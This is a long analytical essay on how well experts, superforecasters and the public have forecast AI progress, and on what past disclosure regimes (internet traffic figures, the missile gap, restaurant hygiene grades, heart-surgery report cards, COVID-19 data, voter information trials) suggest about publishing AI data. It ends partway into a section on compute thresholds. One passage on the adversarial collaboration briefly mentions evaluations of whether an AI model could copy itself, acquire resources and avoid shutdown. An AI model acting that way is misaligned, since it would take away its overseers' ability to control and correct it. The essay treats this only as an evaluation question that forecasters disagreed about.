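
The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting mainly political and economic events. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that debates about AI policy already rest on forecasts that people rarely state. The institute wanted both groups to state their forecasts explicitly, while accepting that both might be wrong.

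Participants forecast in four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made others more accurate. Even so, the median expert's final forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

Nobody can score those estimates yet, but some of the shorter-range questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

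A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The worst score is 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Someone with no idea who answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

One such miss means little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, although they probably all happened because AI progressed faster than almost anyone expected. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-run risk, so the misses do not discredit the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. All the participants could look up past benchmark scores, but that was not enough to make their forecasts accurate.

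### Eighty hours on the same material

In April and May 2023, the institute tried harder to produce agreement through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical that AI threatened humanity. The other eleven were experts who were worried about the threat. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

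| Group | Median hours spent | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 31 | 25% | 20% |

An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but the sceptics' arguments may explain little of the drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

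Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts had in mind what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. They also disagreed partly about timing. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, and the concerned experts saw a 40% chance.

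Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the organisation that became METR, would find that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Publishing that result would therefore remove only about 5% of their disagreement.

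There is a mathematical reason why data often do so little here. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think a coming test has a 20% chance of a reassuring result that would surprise them. If it comes, the expert will drop to 5% and the sceptic, who reads the same result differently, will rise to 3%. If it doesn't, the expert will rise to 30% and the sceptic will drop to 0.5%. The expected gap after the test is

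0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 29.5 = 24 points,

which is exactly the gap they had before. The same holds for any two people who follow Bayes' rule and agree on how likely each result is. Each person's average future estimate must equal their present one, so on average the difference between them can't shrink. They can expect data to bring them together only if they predict different data. A publisher who wants to reduce disagreement should therefore measure things that the two sides forecast differently, even if both sides care more about something else.

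The collaboration involved only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Officials without settled views might well move further. But lack of time and effort can't explain why the sceptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points, since they spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject.

### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

More recent forecasters had far more AI data, but most still underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

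Some of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
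| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
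| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more bullish than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The AI researchers made the largest error in the table, missing by about 28 years on a question in their own field, though the group included more than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences.

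Todd blames two mistakes in reading trends. In early 2025 AI was improving faster than it had before 2024, but nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd had also not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and reports making more accurate forecasts since. This is some of the most direct evidence that following published trends can improve forecasts, though it is one person's account of their own improvement. Todd also needed months of watching the data to improve, and few ministers will spend that long on it.

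Todd finds that most of the forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. People underestimated AI's capabilities much more than its effect on the economy, and many policies depend on the economy.

The company leaders' track record depends on how their predictions are scored. Todd suggests that anyone who read "six months" in a leader's prediction as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. The record is much worse if predictions that come true late count as failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a small anonymous tally of prominent predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by August 2026 had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's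 that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five prominent predictions are a poor sample of what leaders expect, but they show how easily someone could use the same record to argue for or against trusting the companies.

Leaders may have done better than outsiders because they could see private data, or because they tend to expect fast progress. Progress beat expectations on nearly every measure in these 18 months, so anyone with that tendency would have scored well, whatever they knew. Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and if AI progress had stalled in 2025, the same tendencies would have put them at the bottom of the ranking.

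### How far apart informed groups remain

The panel's more recent answers show where the disagreement is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports members' answers in April and May to two questions about METR's time horizon at 80% success.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
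| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about the next few months but differed by nine years on when horizons would reach 8 hours. Going from 3.5 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings. METR estimates that horizons at 50% success have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace they would reach 8 hours by the middle of 2027. The superforecasters' answers imply a doubling time of roughly 10 to 20 months, the experts' about two and a half to three years, and the public's at least seven years. These figures are rough because each compares the medians of two separate questions, and some respondents may have allowed for METR running out of suitable tasks. Still, all three groups seem to have expected a sharp slowdown in a trend they could look up.

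The experts and the superforecasters predicted almost the same figure for the end of 2026, so by the earlier argument about expected gaps, that figure was unlikely to settle anything between them. The date of the first 8-hour result could settle more.

Panel members have also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among members who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, while the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. This fits the idea that shared evidence brings the views of people who follow it closer together but widens the gap between them and everyone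 else. Many individual ratings changed more than the averages did, however, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict when most members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they reach agreement before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Questions of this kind are awkward to forecast, and an error over one had already forced the institute to revise its first report on the panel.

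The AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects something similar far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect that AI will become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The panel's experts gave only a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2039, although the institute's definition is easier to meet.

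Some of this difference is due to timing, since the project published its forecasts six months after the panel answered and had just changed them considerably. A fairer comparison uses what the project's members thought in the spring. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR data. His best guess was that full automation would require an 80% time horizon of about a year. Weeks later, with access to the same METR series, the panel's experts didn't expect a horizon of even one working day until 2030.

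In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trace much of this kind of disagreement to whether the time-horizon trend will bend upwards as AI improves, which past data can't easily settle. METR (2025) also noted significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. To find where forecasters disagreed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how fast progress would become if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. Because everyone considered the same results, any remaining disagreement must be about what those results mean.

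People who follow public data closely can also be badly surprised. The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They published the revision quickly and admit that it may contain modelling errors. But they changed their minds because of evidence about progress inside one company, which a better chart of released models might not have supplied.

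### Agreement about the present

People can agree about what AI does now and still expect very different futures. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared American adults with staff at their own organisation, Anthropic, in *The AI expectations gap*. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed on what it would do next.

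| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 28% (those with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (those with jobs) | Over half |
| Say a task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |
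| Median economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so they are not the respondents' own forecasts. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for more of the difference between the groups' growth figures than any other factor. The groups therefore only partly agree about the present, because they largely agree about which tasks AI can do, but staff report that it already saves them far more time. Benchmark scores could help people agree about what AI can do without changing their views on how much time it saves.

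People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This link was about equally strong in both groups, so different theories of the labour market don't explain the gap.

The surveys also can't show what the public would believe if it had Anthropic's data, because staff differ from the public in other ways. They chose to work for an AI company, many have jobs that AI is unusually good at, and they may want to believe their work matters. The questions also differed slightly. Adults in the public survey could answer "don't know", and the 12–21% who did so on a given question were left out of its results, whereas staff could only skip a question.

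When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. OpenAI had announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem earlier that month. The announcement may have caused the rise, but it seems to have had little effect on people's economic expectations. The growth rate implied by the median answers went from 5.4% to 5.6%.

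The public expects slower AI progress than experts do but is more pessimistic about the results. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, most American adults expected AI to eliminate jobs over the next two decades, while experts' views were more mixed. On the LEAP panel, 42% of the public expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Data that persuaded the public to expect faster progress might therefore make people more worried instead of bringing their outlook closer to the experts'.

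The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that better-informed adults favour stronger regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has a stake in the result. The finding is also a correlation. People who already worry about AI may read more about it, and education or political interest could affect both knowledge and policy views. Menon and Zhang assigned information at random and found no change in support for the policies they asked about.

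### What the same people would have thought without the data

Everyone in these records could see public data on AI, and their errors were still large. Without benchmark scores and compute trends, the errors might have been larger or the disagreements wider. The errors might also have been smaller, if a familiar trend line kept people from taking signs of acceleration seriously. Nobody ran the same tournament with forecasters who had no access to the data, so its effect is unknown.

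Researchers could help test whether published data improves forecasts by comparing forecast errors before and after a data series appeared. For example, they could score forecasts of data-centre capacity from before and after Epoch AI began publishing its estimates. The forecasts should all be made a year ahead, because those made closer to the event are usually more accurate. Researchers would also need comparable questions that no new series covered, because AI may simply have been easier to predict in one period. If the typical error fell from 40% to 25% on data-centre capacity and from 40% to 33% on the comparable questions, about 7 points of the 15-point improvement would probably have happened anyway, and publication might explain the other 8.

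Even that comparison has a weakness, because organisations tend to start measuring something when it becomes important, which is also when forecasters start paying more attention to it. Random assignment would remove this problem, and a panel such as LEAP could do it with little extra work. Before a publisher released a new series, the institute could show it to a randomly chosen half of the panel, collect everyone's forecasts, and score both halves a year later. The other half could not look up the figures because they would not be public yet.

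Such a trial should measure accuracy and agreement separately, because people can agree on a number that is too low. In the spring of 2026, for example, the panel's three groups gave forecasts for the year-end time horizon that were within half an hour of one another. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

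## Evidence from other fields where data were published or withheld

In other fields, authorities have stopped publishing some figures, kept others secret, and required restaurants and hospitals to disclose theirs. Researchers can study how people responded, though the evidence ranges from randomised trials to single historical episodes.

### Internet traffic after 1995

Until 1995 the US National Science Foundation ran the main American internet backbone, the long-distance network that connects smaller ones, and outsiders could find out how much traffic it carried. Commercial providers then took over. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, says true growth figures took five years to emerge because the providers would not release their data.

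In the meantime, many people relied on a claim from UUNET, one of the largest providers, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. Outsiders had no good way to check it. *Growth in the "New Economy"* shows how the claim reached the US government. The software company Inktomi repeated it in a 1997 white paper, and the Commerce Department cited that paper in its April 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which gave the third-hand figure official standing.

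Six months later, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

The claim had once been roughly true. Backbone traffic grew by about 1,000% a year in 1995 and 1996, doubling about every 106 days, before growth fell back to about 100% a year. With no official series to show the slowdown, people kept quoting the old rate. They may also have mistaken one company's growth for everyone's. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, made this point in a message that Min (2010) quoted on a network operators' mailing list.

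Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* connects exaggerated rates of Internet growth to a surge of investment in telecommunications. The crash came in 2000, when investors realised that companies had built or were building far more capacity than demand required. This is weak causal evidence because it concerns one boom, and cheap capital and deregulation also encouraged companies to build.

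Missing data cannot be the whole explanation either. A much better estimate had been public since October 1998, but Odlyzko's *Internet growth* cites serious observers who were still repeating the myth, including a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every 100 days, although the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200. Simple arithmetic would also have exposed the error. CAIDA points out that doubling every 90 days for six years means growing by a factor of 16 million, at a time when most people still used slow modems for about an hour a day.

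So investors could have found better figures if they had looked. But they had no regular series that everyone recognised as the standard, and the companies best placed to supply one benefited from the belief that demand was growing extremely fast.

### The missile gap

After the launch of Sputnik, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

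President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the missile gap. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956 and had found no large missile force. But he could not cite the photographs without revealing what the planes could see, and he could not admit to the flights until the Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes a similar divide between what Eisenhower and the public knew about the satellite. He had received intelligence on Soviet plans for several years, and the public did not know how much he had been told.

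Publishing the government's secret estimates would not have corrected the public's view, however, because the estimates were also wrong. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's forecast from the year before. The last row shows what intelligence analysts later believed.

| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
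| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| Later estimates | 10–25 launchers (September 1961) | 205–235 launchers (mid-1964) |

The agencies shared much of their evidence, yet their forecasts for a date just a year away differed by a factor of four. The highest came from the Air Force, which stood to receive many of the weapons the United States would build in response. If Eisenhower had published only the CIA's central figure, he would have given the scare official support. Publishing all three forecasts would at least have shown how uncertain they were, although even the lowest was too high for 1961.

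Better measurement settled the question of how large the Soviet missile force was. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. On 21 September 1961, the intelligence agencies completed a secret revision of their estimate, which the U.S. State Department later published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*. It reported the first positive identification of Soviet missile bases and put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. Agents and intercepted communications also helped close the information gap, according to an essay from the CIA (1975).

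In February 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters, in what he thought was a private briefing, that there was no missile gap with the Soviet Union, and the White House disowned the remark. In October his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, finally announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead, but he did not explain how he knew. Some historians think that this exposure of Soviet weakness was one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the next year. If they are right, publishing accurate information helped provoke the Soviet Union even as it reassured Americans.

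It is hard to say how much harm the mistaken estimates did. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of them after it knew the truth, so fear of a gap cannot fully explain the build-up. The effect of satellite images on beliefs is much clearer, because the agencies cut their estimates sharply once they could see the bases. But the images could show only what already existed, and the Soviet force then grew quickly. A later estimate in the U.S. State Department collection put it at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, about the size that the Army and Navy had forecast for mid-1963.

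### A grade in the window

Accurate public data help only if people can act on them. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared laws that make organisations publish facts about themselves, and asked why some work and others don't. In their account, people must use the information in a decision they are already making, which requires them to see it at the right moment, understand it and have a real choice. The organisations must then notice that people are choosing differently and respond as the law intended.

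Their model example was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade after its next inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners could now see the result from the pavement. Most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card.

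The economists Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspections to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Diners evidently used the grades, which gave owners a financial reason to care about hygiene.

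Restaurants' average hygiene scores rose from about 75 to 90 over three years, but two changes in the scoring rules accounted for about 10 points of the increase. Jin and Leslie attribute about 4 points to requiring restaurants to display their grade cards. Inspectors might have produced some of those 4 points by scoring more leniently once a low score could hurt a business. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness and concluded that the cards had cut them by 20%.

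*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study appeared. Officials or commentators cited the study's finding on illness in 61% of the debates that the researchers identified. Nobody had re-examined the finding in nearly 15 years, and Ho and his co-authors had relied on it for three years while designing a grading system for Seattle.

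Ho and colleagues collected more data, which undermined the finding that restaurant grade cards had reduced foodborne illness in Los Angeles. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling before restaurants posted the first cards. In 1998, the year the cards were introduced, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California excluding Los Angeles, they found the same apparent benefit, though no county there had changed its grading policy in those years.

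In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) confirmed that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the effect would have to be larger in Orange County than in Los Angeles and to begin before the cards were introduced.

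Still, the reanalysis does not prove that grades had no effect on health. Using Southern California as the comparison, it estimates that compulsory display had zero effect over the original five years, but the margin of error includes a fall of up to about 18%. Ho and colleagues also did not re-examine the results on revenue and inspection scores, so the evidence that diners responded still holds. Nobody has shown that diners became less likely to fall ill.

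Later work supports the claim about diners. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced intention to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. The city had already collected the scores, so the gain came from showing them to people choosing where to eat.

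### Report cards for heart surgery

Hospitals responded strongly to published measures too, but some of what they did harmed patients. In December 1990, New York State began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of figures in November of that year. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients had been, so that hospitals taking hard cases would not look worse than they were.

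The adjustment can account only for what the state records, and a surgeon who has examined the patient knows more. Suppose a hospital has 800 healthier patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 200 sicker ones, of whom 10% die with surgery and 20% without it. If it operates on everyone, 36 people die and its death rate for surgery is 3.6%. If it turns the sicker patients away, its published rate falls to 2%, but 56 people die. If the state's records capture only part of the difference between the two groups, the hospital appears to have improved even after the adjustment.

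To find out whether this happened, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied about 1.8 million cases of elderly Americans admitted with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. They included patients who had no surgery because hospitals choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. They then compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

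After the report cards appeared, the chance that a heart attack patient would have bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All the extra operations went to healthier patients. The study counted patients as sicker if they had been in hospital the year before. These patients had fewer angioplasties, an alternative treatment for blocked arteries, and more repeat heart attacks. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.4% for all patients. Their deaths rose in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, spent more on hospital care for both healthier and sicker patients.

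Dranove and colleagues then repeated the analysis on surgical patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, and deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. Anyone judging the policy by the published figure would have considered it a success.

After report cards were published, more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. The study covers at most four years after publication began, too short a time for poor surgeons to leave or for hospitals to invest in better care. Dranove and colleagues stress that their results do not show that report cards are harmful in general. They suggest reporting outcomes for everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation, because a hospital could not then improve its figures by declining to operate.

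In both cases, people can improve the published measure without improving what it is meant to track. A restaurant can earn an A by cleaning its kitchen or by getting a generous inspector, and a hospital can lower its death rate by improving its surgery or by taking lower-risk patients. Publication rewards both kinds of improvement equally, so people will tend to choose whichever is easier. Cosmetic improvement is easiest when the people being measured control what data go into the figure or know more than the person who compiles it.

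Restaurant inspectors face pressure as well. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, reports some evidence that inspectors have become more lenient over time, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that health insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria did not suit their customers. Diners largely agree on what makes a kitchen clean, but insurance customers may disagree on whether low prices or generous coverage matter more.

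### Official data against official advice

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American authorities published more data, faster, than in any earlier epidemic, hoping people would understand the danger. Many opponents of masks and lockdowns studied the same data closely and drew the opposite conclusion.

In *Viral Visualizations*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected almost 500,000 tweets that discussed charts, maps or dashboards between January and July 2020, with more than 41,000 images. They grouped users by whose tweets they replied to or shared. The fourth-largest group, with over 2,500 users, opposed mask rules and other restrictions. It shared 1,799 charts, the second-most per tweet of the six largest groups, and used much the same kinds of chart as everyone else. The researchers also spent six months reading five Facebook groups with 10,000 to 300,000 followers each, where members criticised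 badly labelled graphs and taught one another to download health department files.

Members of these groups did not need to falsify anything. Some argued that deaths mattered more than cases, because wider testing finds more cases even if the disease has not spread. That is true, but deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a chart of deaths can show no rise just as a new wave begins. Others wanted raw counts instead of rates per person, because they distrusted any processing of the data. In the formal model of selective sharing, an advocate succeeds by picking out unlucky results from small studies. These groups had enormous samples and made their case through their choice of measure instead.

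Withholding data backfired in at least one state. The governor declined to name a bar where an outbreak had started, to protect people's privacy, and activists turned the refusal into a slogan about officials who had the data and would not share it. Activists were sometimes right to be suspicious. Lee and colleagues report that local politicians in Texas found a backlog of unaudited tests that was distorting the state's infection figures, and state officials then brought in a team to investigate. The error would have been harder to find if officials had released only a finished chart.

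Lee and colleagues conclude that more downloadable datasets, clearer charts or better education may not persuade people that an epidemic is urgent. They found that people who are skilled with data can still disagree with experts. Their study does not show that open data turned anyone against masks, because they observed people who had already joined these groups and had no comparison with a place that published less. Without official files, the same people might have relied on rumours.

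### Information for voters

Voters seem an ideal audience for published data because they have a definite decision to make on a fixed date. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) tested whether facts about politicians change how people vote. They planned seven coordinated randomised trials and completed six, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh, in India, did not go ahead.

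In the two months before an election, researchers gave randomly chosen voters a flyer, text message or video about the incumbent's record, such as a legislator's performance in parliament or whether auditors had found irregularities in a town's accounts. Most of the trials first asked people what they believed, so that the researchers could tell whether the information was better or worse than they expected. People's beliefs about a politician had almost no relationship to the politician's measured performance, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

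The information made almost no difference. Good news raised support for the incumbent by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 3.2), and bad news raised it by an estimated 0.4 points (−2.8 to 3.5). Turnout did not detectably change either. The pooled data covered about 24,000 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a change in the votes of 5 people in every 100.

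These trials provide the strongest causal evidence in any of these cases. The teams agreed on their methods in advance and committed to publishing whatever they found, so they could not withhold a disappointing result. The trials offer little support for the idea that voters need only the facts to hold politicians to account. A small effect remains possible, and a swing of two points could decide a close election.

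The information may have had less effect because people received it privately. A voter who reads a damaging audit alone does not know whether the neighbours have read it, and may see no point in abandoning a candidate whom everyone else will support. Newspapers and opposition parties can publicise a figure so that voters know others have seen it too, but the common design of these six trials did not test that. Many voters may also have cared more about party, ethnicity or local favours than about the facts on the flyer.

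### When disclosure works, and how AI differs

Fung, Graham and Weil's two conditions help to explain why these cases turned out so differently.

| Case | Decision the figure could inform | Response of those it described | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | How much network to build | Providers withheld their figures | Weak, with one boom and several causes |
| Missile gap | How many missiles to build | The Soviet Union hid its weakness, then expanded | Clear for beliefs, weak for spending |
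| Hygiene grades | Where to eat | Restaurants raised their scores | Fairly strong for revenue, doubtful for illness |
| Surgical report cards | Where to have an operation | Hospitals favoured healthier patients | Fairly strong, but only for the first few years |
| COVID-19 charts | Whether to support restrictions | Some officials rechecked their data | Descriptive only |
| Voter information | Whom to vote for | Votes hardly moved, so politicians had little to respond to | Strong, from six randomised trials |

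The hygiene grades met both conditions, at least for diners and restaurant owners. The voter campaigns probably failed the first condition. The report cards met it well enough to frighten hospitals, but the hospitals responded partly in the wrong way. The conditions are a useful checklist, but they are not proven. Ho and colleagues point out that the synthesis relied heavily on the Los Angeles study, so there is no longer good evidence that its best example improved health.

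By this checklist, AI trend data should be most useful to people who already make a decision that needs them. An electricity company planning for data centres is like the diner looking at a window, because it must choose soon and knows what the number means for it. A legislator who sees a rising benchmark score is closer to the voter with a flyer. The second condition is harder to apply, because people who publish AI data usually aim to inform the public in general. Unless there is agreement on how developers should respond to the data, nobody can say whether they have responded well.

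AI also changes much faster than hospital quality. New York's report cards described operations from the previous year, but the delay did little harm because a hospital's quality rarely changes much in twelve months. By METR's recent estimate, AI time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year, so a year-old report on them would be badly out of date. Growth rates can also become outdated, as the one for internet traffic did in 1997.

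Frontier AI has very few producers, whereas Los Angeles County had about 20,000 restaurants. A diner who disliked a C grade could choose another restaurant nearby, and most restaurants could not influence the county's rules. If one large AI developer stops reporting, much of the data goes missing, as it did when UUNET and its competitors kept their traffic data private. Having so few developers also rules out the kind of comparison that undermined the hygiene finding, because frontier AI has no comparison group like Orange County. But a few very large sites are easier to watch than thousands of small ones, which is why satellites could count Soviet missile bases and can now track data centres.

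The hardest difference to overcome between AI and these other fields is that many of the AI outcomes people most want to know about have not happened yet. Researchers could count heart attacks, which is how they found that the report cards were misleading, and Ho and colleagues could check the hygiene grades against salmonella cases. AI has produced some outcomes that can be checked, such as security breaches, but nobody can yet compare a capability score with the long-run harm or benefit it is supposed to predict. In this respect AI most resembles the missile gap in 1960, when the argument was about a force that might exist three years later. Photographs could show that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961, but not how many it would decide to build.

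## What has happened to published AI numbers

Some published AI figures have already influenced laws, share prices and company plans. Four have a long enough record to trace their effects: training compute, METR's time horizon, the cost of training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies planning to train a model above it had to tell the government, describe how they would reduce the hazards, and hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The order did not require them to run any particular test. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, set its threshold at 10^25. The law presumes that general-purpose models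 above this threshold pose "systemic risk", and their developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

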